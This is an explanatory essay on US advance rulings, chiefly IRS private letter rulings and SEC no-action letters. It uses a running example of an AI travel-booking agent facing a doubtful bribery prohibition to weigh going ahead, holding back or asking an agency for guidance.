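# Advance rulings and pre-clearance as a way for AI agents to resolve unclear prohibitions

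## Acting, refraining or asking when a prohibition is unclear

An advance ruling is a public authority's written answer, given before someone acts, on how the law or the authority's enforcement policy applies to the facts that person has described. US federal agencies issue them under many names, including private letter rulings on tax, no-action letters on securities, and the Justice Department's opinions on foreign bribery and business review letters on antitrust. People ask for them when they face a doubtful prohibition, a legal rule that a reasonable reader could take to forbid or permit what they plan to do. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for someone with limited supervision, can also face doubtful prohibitions.

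A US medical-device maker might tell the AI agent that books its travel to fly a group of foreign health-ministry officials to a factory and pay for their hotel and a day of sightseeing. The company is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US statute against bribing foreign officials, may or may not forbid these payments. The Act allows genuine travel costs connected with showing a product, which might cover the flights and the hotel, but the day of sightseeing looks more like a gift.

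A human travel clerk who felt uneasy about such an order could ask the legal department, but the developer of an AI agent has to decide beforehand what the agent does when the law is unclear, and the same situation may recur across thousands of bookings. Proposals for law-following AI, meaning agents that refuse to break a specified set of laws even when the principal orders it, also need to address this question, because an agent can't work out what to do from a duty to obey the law when nobody can say what the law covers.

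The agent can book the trip or decline, or someone can put the question to the Justice Department, which prosecutes violations of the Act.

### Going ahead

Booking the trip settles the doubt in the company's favour. Under the rule of lenity, judges similarly read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Rewis v. United States* (1971) that "ambiguity concerning the ambit of criminal statutes should be resolved in favor of lenity." The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (2025) describes the rule as a tie-break between two plausible readings and gives *United States v. Santos* (2008) as an example. In that case, a money-laundering statute punished certain uses of the "proceeds" of crime, which could mean gross receipts or only net profits. A plurality of the justices chose net profits because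 that reading is always better for the defendant.

An actor who applies the rule of lenity to its own conduct reads an unclear prohibition in its own favour and goes ahead. This use of the rule is doubtful, because lenity tells judges how to decide a case. It applies only after a prosecutor has brought charges, and by then the device maker will probably have paid for an investigation and a defence, however the court rules. The reasons behind the rule also concern courts. *Reviving lenity*, Harawa's December 2025 column on SCOTUSblog, discusses *United States v. Wiltberger* (1820), in which the government charged a man with manslaughter on an American ship in a Chinese river under a statute about killings on the "high seas". Chief Justice John Marshall granted that the government's argument had force as policy but rejected it because only the legislature may define crimes. That principle limits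 what judges may do to a defendant and does not authorise a company to choose whichever reading suits it.

The justices also disagree about how much doubt is needed to trigger the rule of lenity. In a concurrence to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wooden v. United States* (2022), Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that lenity applies only when a statute remains "grievously ambiguous" after a court has used every other tool of interpretation, and that it therefore "rarely if ever" matters. In the same case, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that judges should turn to lenity as soon as the traditional tools yield no clear answer. According to Harawa, every federal court of appeals has at different times applied both the stricter test and a looser one that requires only reasonable doubt about the statute's reach.

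Kavanaugh objected to a looser trigger because people disagree about what is ambiguous and no objective measure exists to settle who is right. The objection applies more strongly to an agent than to a judge, because a judge hears both sides before deciding, while the travel agent has instructions only from a principal that wants the trip to happen.

Corriston (2024) reports in the *Fordham Law Review* that several leading scholars see a class pattern in the case law, with the Supreme Court repeatedly using lenity to protect white-collar defendants and declining to use it for people convicted of blue-collar crimes. The device maker might take some comfort from this, but few defendants reach the Supreme Court, so the pattern is weak support for a booking decision.

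### Holding back

Restraint means treating an unclear prohibition as if it applied. The travel agent could refuse to book the whole trip, or it could book the flights and hotel and leave out the sightseeing. The second option hurts the company much less, but the agent still has to guess what the prohibition covers.

Harawa describes lenity as a rule about who bears the risk of uncertainty in the criminal law, and argues that the government bore that risk for most of the Court's history. An actor who refrains because a prohibition is unclear takes on all of that risk. If the company cancels the trip and it was lawful all along, the officials never see the factory and the company may lose a sale.

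How much an actor can lose by refraining depends on how broadly someone might plausibly read the statute, and officials sometimes read statutes very broadly. The Congressional Research Service describes *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a prosecution under a computer-crime statute that punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access". The government read the statute to cover any use of a computer for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court rejected that reading, noting that it would have covered an employee who read personal email on a work computer. An agent that strictly avoided anything the statute might prohibit would have had to refuse to open that email until the Court ruled.

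Refraining also leaves the statute unclear, so the next agent with the same instruction faces the same doubt, as does the original agent a week later.

### Asking

The remaining option is to ask for an advance ruling. Legal scholars usually call these rulings "individualized guidance", which *Individualized Guidance in the Federal Bureaucracy* (Shalini Bhargava Ray, 2024) defines as guidance or advice that an agency produces when a person or company asks how the law applies to their prospective conduct. Some advance rulings interpret the law. Others state only what enforcement action, if any, the authority currently plans to take, and leave open whether the act is lawful.

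Several other instruments resemble an advance ruling but differ in what a requester (the person or company that asks) can expect to get.

When an activity requires a permit, the law forbids it until an official allows it, so acting without the permit is itself illegal. An advance ruling is optional, and a company that flies the officials in without one has done nothing wrong if the trip itself was lawful.

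Someone applying for a waiver accepts that the rule covers the act and wants the agency to authorise the violation beforehand. The device maker instead wants to know whether the bribery statute covers the trip at all. Ray left both permits and waivers out of her study because they grant permission rather than give advice.

Under 5 U.S.C. 554(e), a provision of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, an agency may at its discretion issue a declaratory order "to terminate a controversy or remove uncertainty". The order binds both the government and the party that sought it, and courts can enforce it. *Individualized Guidance* (2024), a recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work and proposes improvements, notes that declaratory orders are final and legally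 binding, while most individualized guidance is neither. An order therefore gives a company more certainty than a letter, but agencies have made little use of this power. As Ray recounts, the law professor Burnele Powell complained in the 1980s that agencies were giving provisional advice when they could have been building up a body of binding decisions, and Emily Bremer renewed the call for declaratory orders in 2015.

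Last, the device maker can pay a law firm for an opinion, and will probably do so before writing to any official. A good opinion may arrive sooner than a ruling and be better reasoned. But it does not bind the government, so a prosecutor can still disagree.

### How federal agencies answer

Ray, a law professor at the University of Alabama, carried out her study for ACUS. She read agencies' public documents and held 32 interviews by video or telephone between September 2023 and January 2024, covering seven areas of regulation from tax to criminal law. The sample leans heavily towards the people who give the advice, with 28 current or former federal employees and four interviewees from regulated firms. Ray found her government interviewees by starting with ACUS's members and asking each for further names. The study is good evidence of what agencies do but much weaker evidence of how often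 requesters get a useful answer, and it contains no count of requests that agencies refused or never answered.

Ray's main finding is that agencies' answers vary in form, from formal opinions that follow a statutory procedure and that senior officials review, to emails and telephone calls. Congress requires some agencies to give formal advice. Ray lists the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act among the statutes that impose this duty, so the device maker at least has an office to write to. Other agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), advise at their own discretion. Most agencies publish their formal answers, often in a searchable database, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission answers questions about product standards by email and does not publish the emails.

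Supervision and reliability vary just as much. Reliance here means acting in good faith on an official answer, within the facts the requester disclosed. The table compares four kinds of answer, drawing on Ray's report and her short account of the work in The Regulatory Review, *Promoting Consistency and Transparency in Individualized Guidance*.

| Answer | Who approves it | Who may rely on it against the agency |
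|---|---|---|
| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) private letter ruling | Attorneys in a specialist branch, with senior officials on unclear issues | The requesting taxpayer only |
| Labor Department opinion letter on wages and hours | The head of the division | The requester and anyone in a similar situation |
| Federal Election Commission advisory opinion | The commissioners, by vote | People whose conduct is the same or substantially similar |
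| SEC no-action letter | Staff of one division | Nobody, as a defence to enforcement |

The right-hand column gives the legal position, but agencies are often more lenient in practice. Agency staff told Michael Asimow, who studied the same subject for ACUS fifty years earlier, that it was "almost unthinkable" for someone who had relied on their advice in good faith to suffer for it. Ray takes up Asimow's suggestion that an agency may keep to its advice out of custom even where no court would force it to. Custom may be enough for someone who deals with an agency often and has experienced counsel, but it is less reliable for a developer writing a fixed instruction for an AI agent, because a custom can lapse without any change in the text of the law.

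Asimow found that most agencies advised freely, but Ray found more reluctance. Some agencies told her that legal advice to the public was outside their role, and others worried about staff time or too many requests. One had tried giving individual answers but stopped because it felt it was "putting a thumb on the scale" for some firms in a market. Unequal access to advice also raises a fairness concern. Agencies that regulate banks and other wealthy parties tend to offer careful written answers, while agencies that deal with individuals of modest means tend to offer a telephone line or nothing.

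A change of administration can shut down a procedure that requesters had planned to use. The Labor Department's letters give some of the broadest protection in the table, but the department issued none during the Obama administration, when progressives regarded them as a way for employers to excuse violations. The Trump administration quickly resumed them.

Court rulings may make agencies more reluctant to advise. Courts have usually held that a staff letter is too provisional to challenge in court, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. has reasoned that suits over informal advice would discourage agencies from giving it. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, however, has since allowed two challenges, one in 2022 to the Labor Department's advice on employee benefits and one in 2023 to the withdrawal of a no-action letter by the Commodity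 Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. Ray thinks these rulings could affect agencies' willingness to advise, though she leaves open whether other courts will follow.

### What the Administrative Conference advised

ACUS adopted Recommendation 2024-2 on 13 June 2024. Its fifteen paragraphs are based on Ray's study. Asimow's study had also led to proposals, but ACUS never adopted them. Agencies may follow or ignore the recommendation, which covers only written answers.

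The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) first advises agencies to answer written requests about a requester's specific circumstances, as far as their resources, priorities and missions allow. This qualification gives a reluctant agency ample room to decline. Agencies should not treat an answer as a new standard that they can enforce against the public. ACUS observes that people may follow even non-binding guidance strictly to lower their perceived risk of a penalty, so a cautious letter can lead many people besides the requester to hold back.

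The paragraphs on reliance matter most to someone deciding whether to ask. Each agency should decide when a requester, or anyone else, may rely on an answer, and should state this in the answer. The factors ACUS lists include how complete and accurate the requester's facts were, whether the facts or the law have since changed, how senior the officials behind the answer were, and whether refusing reliance would cause significant hardship. Where an agency recognises no right to rely, it should still be lenient, when that is lawful, towards people who followed the guidance, for instance by reducing a penalty or enforcing only against future conduct. On these terms, the device maker would know from the letter how much protection it had and that the protection depended on having mentioned the sightseeing.

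The rest mostly covers how to run the procedure. Agencies should publish, in the Federal Register and on their websites, how to ask, what they will not answer, what information to include, what it costs and, where practicable, how long it takes. They should accept requests electronically and keep past answers where staff can find them, so that similar questions get similar replies. They should post answers of wider interest online with protected information removed, and mark any answer they later withdraw or change. If other people have relevant information or could be significantly affected, the agency should consider inviting their views before it replies. Under the final paragraph, agencies should periodically review their answers for questions that deserve a general rule, so that later requesters need not ask.

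## IRS private letter rulings

A private letter ruling is an advance ruling by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on a taxpayer's own case. Eight specialist offices within the IRS's Office of Chief Counsel issue these rulings, normally before the taxpayer reports the transaction on a return. Every year, the IRS reissues the rules for requesting one. The 2026 rules are in Revenue Procedure 2026-1, the first item in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025) of 29 December.

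Suppose the device maker from the earlier example wants to spin off its dental business by giving its shareholders the stock of the subsidiary that runs it. If the spinoff meets the conditions in section 355 of the Internal Revenue Code, the shareholders owe no tax when they receive the stock, but if it fails any of them, both the company and its shareholders could face large tax bills. It can be unclear whether a spinoff meets some of the conditions, such as having a genuine business purpose, so the company decides to ask the IRS for a ruling.

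The spinoff is lawful whatever the IRS answers. A tax ruling usually settles how much tax is owed, whereas the company was unsure whether it could legally fly foreign officials to its factory. A tax question can also depend on whether an act is legal. Section 162(c) of the Code denies a deduction for a payment to a foreign official that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act makes unlawful, so the company's tax on the trip depends partly on the bribery statute. But an IRS ruling that allowed the deduction would settle only the tax, and the Justice Department could still prosecute.

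### From the first call to the published ruling

The company can begin with a pre-submission conference, an optional meeting or telephone call about the planned request. The office holds one only if it has time, the IRS ordinarily rules on the subject, and the company gives its name and intends to file. The company usually has to send a draft of its request beforehand, and nothing officials say at the conference binds the IRS. If the company then decides not to file, the office may send its views on the issue to the officials who would audit the company's return, so even this informal step can draw attention to a plan.

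The request must state all the facts about the spinoff, including the business reasons for it, and attach the contracts and other relevant documents. The company must also give its own view of the tax result, cite authorities for that view and state whether the law is uncertain. The IRS strongly encourages it to discuss contrary authorities. In a difficult case, officials can demand those authorities and may refuse to rule if the company doesn't provide them. The company must also disclose whether it or a related company has asked about a similar issue before, which makes it hard to ask again after an unwelcome answer without the IRS noticing.

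An officer of the company with personal knowledge of the facts then signs a declaration, under penalties of perjury, that the request contains all the relevant facts and that they are true. The company's lawyer or accountant may sign the request but not this declaration. An officer appointed only to obtain the ruling may not sign the declaration either.

A support branch logs the request and passes it to the branch that handles the subject. Within 21 calendar days of that branch receiving the request, its representative contacts the company or its lawyer. Where possible, the representative says whether they will recommend the ruling the company wants, an adverse ruling or no ruling. If the company is unlikely to get the ruling it wants, the representative also says whether minor changes to the transaction would lead to a favourable ruling, though they will not redesign it. The company can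 still change its plan at this point, which it could not do if an auditor found the problem after the return was filed.

The representative may also ask for more information. The company has 21 days to send it, unless a branch reviewer agrees to an extension. It must repeat the perjury declaration each time it sends information. If it misses the deadline, the office closes the request, and the company must pay a second fee to reopen it.

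Every requester is entitled to one meeting with the office, called the "conference of right", normally after the branch has studied the case. Someone with authority to sign the ruling attends. The officials explain their tentative decision and their reasons but make no commitment, and nobody may record the meeting. The requester can't appeal to a more senior official. It gets another conference only if the office later proposes to rule against it on a new issue or on new grounds, or chooses to offer one.

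After the conference, the representative tells the company orally what the office has concluded. If the conclusion is adverse, the company has ten calendar days to withdraw its request before the office issues the ruling. If the company withdraws, the office keeps the papers and will generally notify the officials who audit the company, sometimes adding its views on the issue. It generally sends no notice if the company states in writing that it has abandoned the transaction, or if the office had not yet formed an adverse opinion. A company that withdraws and drops its plan therefore loses little beyond what it spent on the request.

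Section 6110 of the Code makes the text of issued rulings public. Before publication, the IRS removes names, addresses and identifying numbers, and the company that requested the ruling can ask for further deletions if it cites a statutory ground for each. The company has 20 days to object to the version the IRS proposes to publish, and it can ask for a delay while the transaction is unfinished. Because companies can withdraw their requests when they learn the IRS will rule against them, the published rulings probably make the IRS look more accommodating than it is. A tax lawyer or AI agent using them to predict the next ruling would need to allow for the withdrawn requests.

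### Fees and delay

A letter ruling is the most elaborate answer the IRS gives to individual taxpayers, apart from a closing agreement, which is a final settlement of a specific issue or liability. The table lists the main kinds of answer under the IRS procedure for 2026.

| Form of answer | When the IRS gives it | Standard fee in 2026 | Binding on the IRS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter ruling | On a taxpayer's own facts, usually before it files a return | $43,700 | Yes, with conditions |
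| Closing agreement | When there is good reason to settle a matter for good | $43,700 if requested without a ruling | Yes, except for fraud, malfeasance or misrepresentation |
| Determination letter | When clearly established rules answer the question, usually after the transaction | $275 | Yes, with conditions |
| Information letter | To point out settled law without applying it to the facts | None | No |
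| Oral advice | At officials' discretion, as time permits | None | No |

The automated answers on the IRS website don't bind the agency either. A taxpayer cannot strengthen oral advice by writing to confirm it, because the IRS does not reply to such letters or treat its silence as agreement.

Requesters with lower gross incomes pay less for a letter ruling. The fee is $3,450 for a person or company with gross income below $400,000, and $9,775 for one with at least $400,000 but less than $10 million. Affiliated companies that ask for substantially identical rulings pay the full fee once and $4,370 for each additional ruling. Requesters pay in advance, and the IRS generally keeps the fee. It may refund the fee if it issues no ruling, depending partly on how much work its staff have already done.

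These reductions only partly address Ray's concern that wealthy parties get better advice from federal agencies generally. An employee on an ordinary salary would still pay $3,450, possibly to settle a question about a few hundred dollars in tax.

The fee is only part of the cost. The IRS estimates that the paperwork takes a requester between 1 and 200 hours, with an average of 80. If a tax lawyer charged $600 an hour, 80 hours would cost $48,000, which is more than the standard fee. A request about a spinoff probably takes longer than average.

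Few taxpayers request letter rulings. By the same estimate, 3,956 people and organisations file paperwork under the procedure each year. That figure includes requesters who want only a determination letter and those who later withdraw, so the number of letter rulings issued under it is presumably lower. The IRS processed 271.4 million returns and supplemental documents in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* (2026). That is roughly 69,000 for every requester. The law professor Yehonatan Givati attributes the rarity of requests largely to the strategic disadvantages of asking.

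The procedure sets time limits for the branch's first contact and for the company's replies, but no general deadline for the ruling. The IRS usually takes requests in the order they arrive and advises taxpayers to file well before the transaction. It expedites a request only in "rare and unusual cases", such as when a court has imposed a deadline or a company faces a hostile takeover. The requester must show that it could not reasonably have foreseen or controlled the emergency and that it asked as soon as it could. A board meeting or closing date that the company chose itself is not enough.

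The device maker would have to use the separate fast track in Revenue Procedure 2023-26, because the office that handles corporate transactions has its own rules for urgent requests. A company that requests the fast track must draft the proposed ruling itself.

Two consecutive waits of the 21-day periods alone take six weeks. A company can plan a spinoff around that delay, but an AI agent asked to book a flight could not wait that long without in effect refusing the instruction.

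### Paying to correct a missed filing

Taxpayers also need letter rulings to fix paperwork mistakes, so many rulings have little to do with unclear law. Accountants have objected to the price.

The objection concerns S corporations, companies that elect to have their shareholders, rather than the company, pay income tax on the profits. Some file this election late or incorrectly. Revenue Procedure 2013-30 lets them fix many such mistakes without a fee, but only within three years and 75 days of the election's intended effective date. According to Thomson Reuters' *CPAs Renew Call for Lower S Corp PLR Request User Fees*, a company that misses this limit by one day has to request a private letter ruling (PLR). The ruling costs $14,500 for a late election and generally $43,700 for an election that was invalid or that the company accidentally ended.

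In December 2025, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA, 2025) asked the Treasury and the IRS to create a cheaper category for routine S corporation cases. It singled out companies that need a ruling on an invalid or lapsed election only because they missed the deadline for the free procedure. It argued that the fees are out of proportion to such simple cases and may discourage companies from correcting their mistakes voluntarily. AICPA had also asked for lower fees in 2016. Two weeks after the 2025 request, the IRS published its 2026 fee schedule with both fees unchanged.

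The accountants have a good argument under section 7528 of the Code, which requires the Treasury to set fees by category after considering the average time and difficulty of requests in each. A request to fix a defective election form and a request about a corporate spinoff differ in both respects, yet both can now cost $43,700. The complaint is weaker for the smallest companies because they pay reduced fees. But a business's gross income for this purpose is calculated without subtracting the cost of the goods it sold, so a wholesaler with $11 million in sales pays the full fee even if it makes almost no profit. Some owners in this position plausibly leave the defective election uncorrected and hope that no auditor notices.

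Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Issues PLR Granting Extension to File Accounting Method Changes for Inventory* (2026) describes a May 2026 ruling that made this kind of repair. A taxpayer had changed how it identified costs and allocated them to its inventory. The change required Form 3115, but the taxpayer's accountant forgot to upload the original forms with its electronic return. The taxpayer had sent duplicates to the IRS on time, and its return already followed the new accounting methods, so the IRS had the information it needed.

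The taxpayer asked for more time under Treasury regulation section 301.9100, which allows the IRS to excuse some late filings. Applicants must supply sworn statements from the people who know how the mistake happened. The IRS concluded that the taxpayer had acted reasonably and in good faith, and gave it 45 calendar days to file the originals. The standard fee for this type of request is now $13,900. If the change was one the IRS permits automatically, the taxpayer would have paid no fee had it filed the forms correctly.

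Nobody in this case seems to have doubted what the law required. The taxpayer had failed to meet a requirement and wanted the IRS to excuse the failure, so the ruling is closer to a waiver than to advice on an unclear rule. The same is true of the ruling described in Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Issues PLR Granting C Corporation Extension to Make Tax-Exempt Entity Election* (2026), in which the IRS gave a company 60 days to make an election it had left out of its return by mistake. Any count of letter rulings will therefore overstate how often taxpayers use them to resolve legal doubt.

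### What the requester can rely on

If the device maker receives a favourable ruling, it attaches a copy to its tax return or, when filing electronically, gives the ruling's date and control number. An auditor then checks whether the return follows the ruling, whether the company described the important facts accurately, whether it carried out the spinoff substantially as proposed, and whether the law has changed. If these checks find no problem, the auditor should apply the ruling. An auditor who thinks the ruling itself is wrong must refer the question to the office that issued it.

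The IRS may revoke or modify a ruling that it finds to be mistaken or that no longer matches its current views. A new statute, regulation or Supreme Court decision can also override one. Formally, a revocation applies to every tax year that the IRS can still reopen, unless the agency uses its power under section 7805(b) of the Code to limit the effect. Its stated policy is generally to spare the requester when three conditions hold:

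- the applicable law has not changed;
- the IRS originally issued the ruling for a proposed transaction;
- the taxpayer relied on the ruling in good faith and would lose from a retroactive revocation.

The IRS will still revoke the ruling retroactively if the device maker's request left out or misstated a fact that controlled the outcome, or if the facts at the time of the spinoff differed materially from those in the ruling. A taxpayer that completes a transaction before the ruling arrives also has no protection against retroactive revocation, because it did not rely on the ruling when it acted.

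For conduct that continues over time, protection ordinarily lasts until the IRS changes its position. In the procedure's example, a ruling treats certain payments to a taxpayer as tax-free. If the IRS later revokes the ruling, the taxpayer ordinarily keeps that treatment only for payments received between the ruling and the revocation. Someone who relied on a ruling when programming software to repeat a transaction would therefore need to watch for revocation, and for any change in the facts, as long as the software ran.

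Other taxpayers get much less from a ruling, because section 6110(k)(3) of the Code bars them from citing it as precedent. A competitor planning an identical spinoff would need to request its own ruling, even if it used the same tax adviser. The device maker's shareholders, however, may rely on the company's ruling for directly related items on their own returns, such as the tax value of their stock.

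A published ruling can still help taxpayers other than its recipient avoid a penalty. The Code penalises taxpayers who substantially understate their tax, but generally spares those with "substantial authority" for their position. Under Treasury regulation 26 CFR 1.6662-4, private letter rulings count as authority, although most that are more than ten years old get very little weight. A competitor that copied the device maker's spinoff and lost in court would still owe the tax, but the ruling could help it avoid the penalty.

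A closing agreement gives the requester firmer protection than a letter ruling. Under section 7121 of the Code, it is final unless there is fraud, malfeasance or misrepresentation of a material fact, so the IRS can't withdraw from it because its views have changed. A taxpayer may request a closing agreement together with a letter ruling or instead of one. Unless there is an advantage in settling the matter permanently, the taxpayer must show good reasons for wanting the agreement and that it will not disadvantage the government. The IRS can also require a closing agreement before issuing a ruling.

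### Questions the IRS will not answer

The IRS may decline to rule even if a taxpayer has real doubts and can pay the $43,700 fee. It won't rule on hypothetical situations or alternative versions of a plan, so the device maker cannot submit three designs for its spinoff and ask which is safe. It also ordinarily refuses if its auditors are examining the same issue on one of the taxpayer's earlier returns, or if the taxpayer is litigating that issue.

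A request must ordinarily concern the requester's own tax position. Trade associations cannot ask on behalf of their members, and a company cannot ask only about the tax its customers will owe. For example, a developer of tax-preparation software could not use a letter ruling to check how the software treats a deduction on its users' returns.

The IRS also tends to decline the easiest and hardest questions. It generally does not issue "comfort" rulings, which address points that published law already answers clearly, though spinoffs and several other corporate transactions are exempt from this restriction. It also generally declines questions that it cannot readily resolve before it publishes a regulation or other guidance. Officials may still rule in the meantime if the answer seems reasonably certain. If the answer does not seem reasonably certain, they may still try to reach one where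 that would best serve tax administration. A requester is therefore more likely to get an answer to a moderately doubtful question than to one the law leaves entirely unsettled, where an answer would be most useful.

The IRS publishes lists of further subjects on which it will not rule. Revenue Procedure 2026-3 covers domestic matters, and Revenue Procedure 2026-7 covers international ones, as Bloomberg Tax's *Updated List of Matters IRS Will Not Issue Letter Rulings, Determination Letters* (2026) reports. The IRS will not rule on many questions because the answer depends on facts that officials cannot check from a letter. Revenue Procedure 2026-1 also contains a refusal that matters to staffing agencies and their clients. If two businesses share control of a worker and one already treats the worker as its employee, the IRS ordinarily will not rule on which one is the employer.

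None of these lists is complete. The IRS may decline any request in the interest of "sound tax administration", including when it is short of staff or money. If it declines for that reason, it says it will treat other taxpayers with the same question consistently and consider adding the subject to the published list.

The IRS also changes which issues it will rule on from year to year. In June 2026 an official in its corporate office said the IRS might be ready to resume rulings on "significant issues" within corporate transactions, but that the office did not intend to look deeply into every issue companies might raise, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Cautions on Scope of ‘Significant-Issue’ Ruling Program* (2026). If the programme returns, the device maker might be able to ask about the one condition it doubts and leave its lawyers to judge the rest of the spinoff.

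## SEC no-action letters

In a no-action letter, agency staff state that they would not recommend enforcement if the requester does what it has described. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, has issued such letters for decades. Unlike most IRS letter rulings, an SEC letter concerns a possible violation of the law, which is closer to the device maker's question about its foreign visitors.

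Suppose the same company needs new investors and plans to pay a retired executive a percentage of whatever his acquaintances invest. US law generally forbids acting as a securities broker without registering with the SEC, and the executive isn't registered. Brokers typically earn a percentage, but he would only make introductions, so the company can't tell whether the prohibition covers him.

### From the request to publication

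The company or its lawyer writes to the SEC division that handles the subject, in this case the Division of Trading and Markets. Under the instructions in the SEC's *Division of Trading and Markets No-Action, Exemptive, and Interpretive Letters*, the request should cite the specific statutory provision, name everyone involved and give all the facts needed to reach a conclusion. It should also explain why there may be a problem and give the writer's reasoned opinion on it. The division won't answer questions about unnamed people or hypothetical situations, and it doesn't want a request to cover every situation that might arise later. It encourages requesters to search its earlier letters first and send in what they find.

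Trade associations can apparently request no-action letters. The division has written many times to one, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association. The IRS, by contrast, does not let an association make requests on its members' behalf.

Ray could not interview current SEC staff, so her account of the next steps relies largely on a 1987 article by Thomas Lemke, a former chief counsel of an SEC division. A staff attorney who knows the subject researches the law in public sources and the SEC's internal ones. If the question concerns other divisions, the attorney coordinates the reply with them. A supervisor reviews the draft reply, and more senior officials may too if the issue is new or significant.

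The attorney accepts the facts in the request without investigating them. The SEC's list of what a request should contain doesn't include a sworn declaration, which the IRS requires, but a requester gains little by misstating the facts because the letter covers only the conduct it describes. A letter about someone who only makes introductions will not help the retired executive if he also negotiates the price of the shares.

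Under 17 CFR 202.1(d), SEC staff generally refer a question to the commissioners who head the agency if it is of substantial importance and the issues are "novel or highly complex". A requester can ask for a referral. The commissioners' view is more authoritative than the staff's, but they may decline to give one.

The SEC then publishes the request and the reply, including the names. Under eCFR's *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications*, a requester can ask the SEC to keep both confidential for up to 120 days after the reply. If staff refuse, the requester has 30 days to withdraw the request. If it does, the SEC sends no reply and keeps the request in its files without publishing it. The device maker could use the 120 days to finish raising money before competitors learned how it had found its investors. After that its name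 would be public, whereas a published tax ruling would keep it anonymous.

The SEC's instructions mention no fee and set no deadline for a reply. A requester pays mainly for legal work, which would cost $24,000 if a lawyer charging $600 an hour spent 40 hours on the request.

Informal questions are cheaper and faster. In 2013, the SEC told people who sent them to expect a call from the assigned attorney or accountant within one business day. It would not discuss hypothetical situations, or whether someone counted as an "affiliate" or controlled a company. A 1970 report for ACUS, which Ray cites, found that staff were cautious on the telephone and avoided specific conclusions about a course of action unless they had a written request with all the relevant facts. The device maker could probably learn by telephone which rules to read, but not whether it may pay the executive.

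### Enforcement intentions and legal interpretations

The SEC's *Informal Guidance Program for Small Entities* (1997) distinguishes no-action letters from interpretive letters, in which a division explains what a provision means in the situation the requester describes.

In a pure no-action letter, staff would tell the device maker that they do not plan to take action over the payments to the executive. Their reason might be that he is not a broker, or that he is one but the case is too small to matter. In an interpretive letter, staff would state that someone who only makes introductions on these terms is not a broker. The interpretive letter is more useful to a company that wants to know the law, and to anyone else planning a similar arrangement.

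No-action letters often combine legal interpretation with the staff's position on enforcement. Scholars whom Ray cites find that the distinction "is frequently blurred", and the SEC's *No Action Letters*, a short explanation for investors, notes that most letters analyse the facts and discuss the applicable law before announcing the staff's position. A lawyer can often infer a reading of the law from such a letter, although the staff have promised only not to recommend enforcement.

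The Commission, or a division acting for it, can sometimes grant an exemption instead of a no-action letter. An exemption releases the recipient from a legal requirement on stated conditions, and other people ordinarily can't rely on it. It would protect the device maker better than a letter, but it is a form of permission and would not settle whether the executive was ever a broker.

### A letter on tokenised securities

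On 11 December 2025, the Division of Trading and Markets issued a no-action letter to the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central depository that holds securities for US banks and brokers and tracks their entitlements. DTC wanted to let these firms hold some of their entitlements as tokens, which are digital records on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers), and transfer the tokens directly to one another.

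A clearing agency such as DTC must ordinarily file a proposed rule change with the SEC before it introduces a service like this. It must also meet detailed standards for its computer systems and risk management. The staff agreed not to recommend enforcement under several of these requirements while DTC ran a first version of the service. The letter is mainly a statement of enforcement intention, since the staff did not declare the requirements inapplicable.

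The staff's position depends on DTC keeping the service as narrow as it described. Firms choose whether to take part, and they can send tokens only to digital wallets registered with DTC. The eligible securities are shares in the Russell 1000 index of large US companies, funds that track major indices, and US Treasury debt. DTC gives the tokens no value as collateral when it calculates how much risk a firm poses, so a fault in the new system should not weaken DTC's existing safeguards.

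The relief lasts three years from the launch of the service. A rival depository could study the letter but would need its own, and DTC would have to go back to the staff if it wanted to tokenise shares in small companies. These limits let the staff observe a new technology in use before anyone writes a permanent rule for it. However, DTC must build a business on permission that will lapse unless the SEC acts again.

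### What a letter is worth

In a favourable letter, the staff of one SEC division tell the device maker what they intend to do, but they can change their position later. The commissioners decide whether to bring a case, and the SEC reserves the right to act against staff advice. A small company gets one modest legal benefit, because a 1996 statute lets a court or agency consider the advice as evidence when deciding whether a proposed fine or damages award is reasonable.

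In general, only the requester may rely on a no-action letter. The Division of Investment Management, which oversees funds and advisers, usually lets others rely on its letters if their facts are substantially similar, and the remaining divisions specify when they do so. Anyone who may rely on a letter can expect consistent treatment from the staff, but the letter is no defence if the Commission sues.

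A no-action letter does not bind private plaintiffs, who can still sue. Go Syfert's *New York City Employees' Ret. Sys. v. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n* (1995), an online record of a federal appeals case, reports the court's view that such a letter does not change anyone's legal rights or duties. *Should Judicial Deference To The SEC Be Strong, Weak or Non-Existent?* (2014) describes how Wal-Mart left a shareholder's proposal out of its 2014 voting materials after SEC staff issued a no-action letter in its favour. The shareholder, an Episcopal church in New York called Trinity Wall Street, sued anyway, and a federal judge in Delaware agreed to hear the claim even though the shareholders' meeting had already taken place. Wal-Mart won on appeal in 2015.

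Lawyers nevertheless study the published letters closely. Ray describes them as a body of "soft law" from which practitioners work out the Commission's thinking. *Legal Status of the SEC's Manual of Publicly Available Telephone Interpretations* (2006) says lawyers rely on a related source, the staff's published telephone answers, largely because there is no other authority on the finer points of securities regulation. The Commission sometimes strengthens a staff position by citing it with approval when adopting a rule.

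Courts have also relied on the letters. In *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters* (1998), law professor Donna Nagy objects to how they do it. She found that judges had variously called the letters law, orders, rulings, informal opinions and prosecutorial decisions. She traces this confusion to a more basic mistake. Many courts treat a staff interpretation as if the full Commission had formally adopted it, and accept it without analysing the provision themselves. Nagy argues that legal doctrine does not justify this automatic deference and that judges should examine a letter's reasoning before relying on it.

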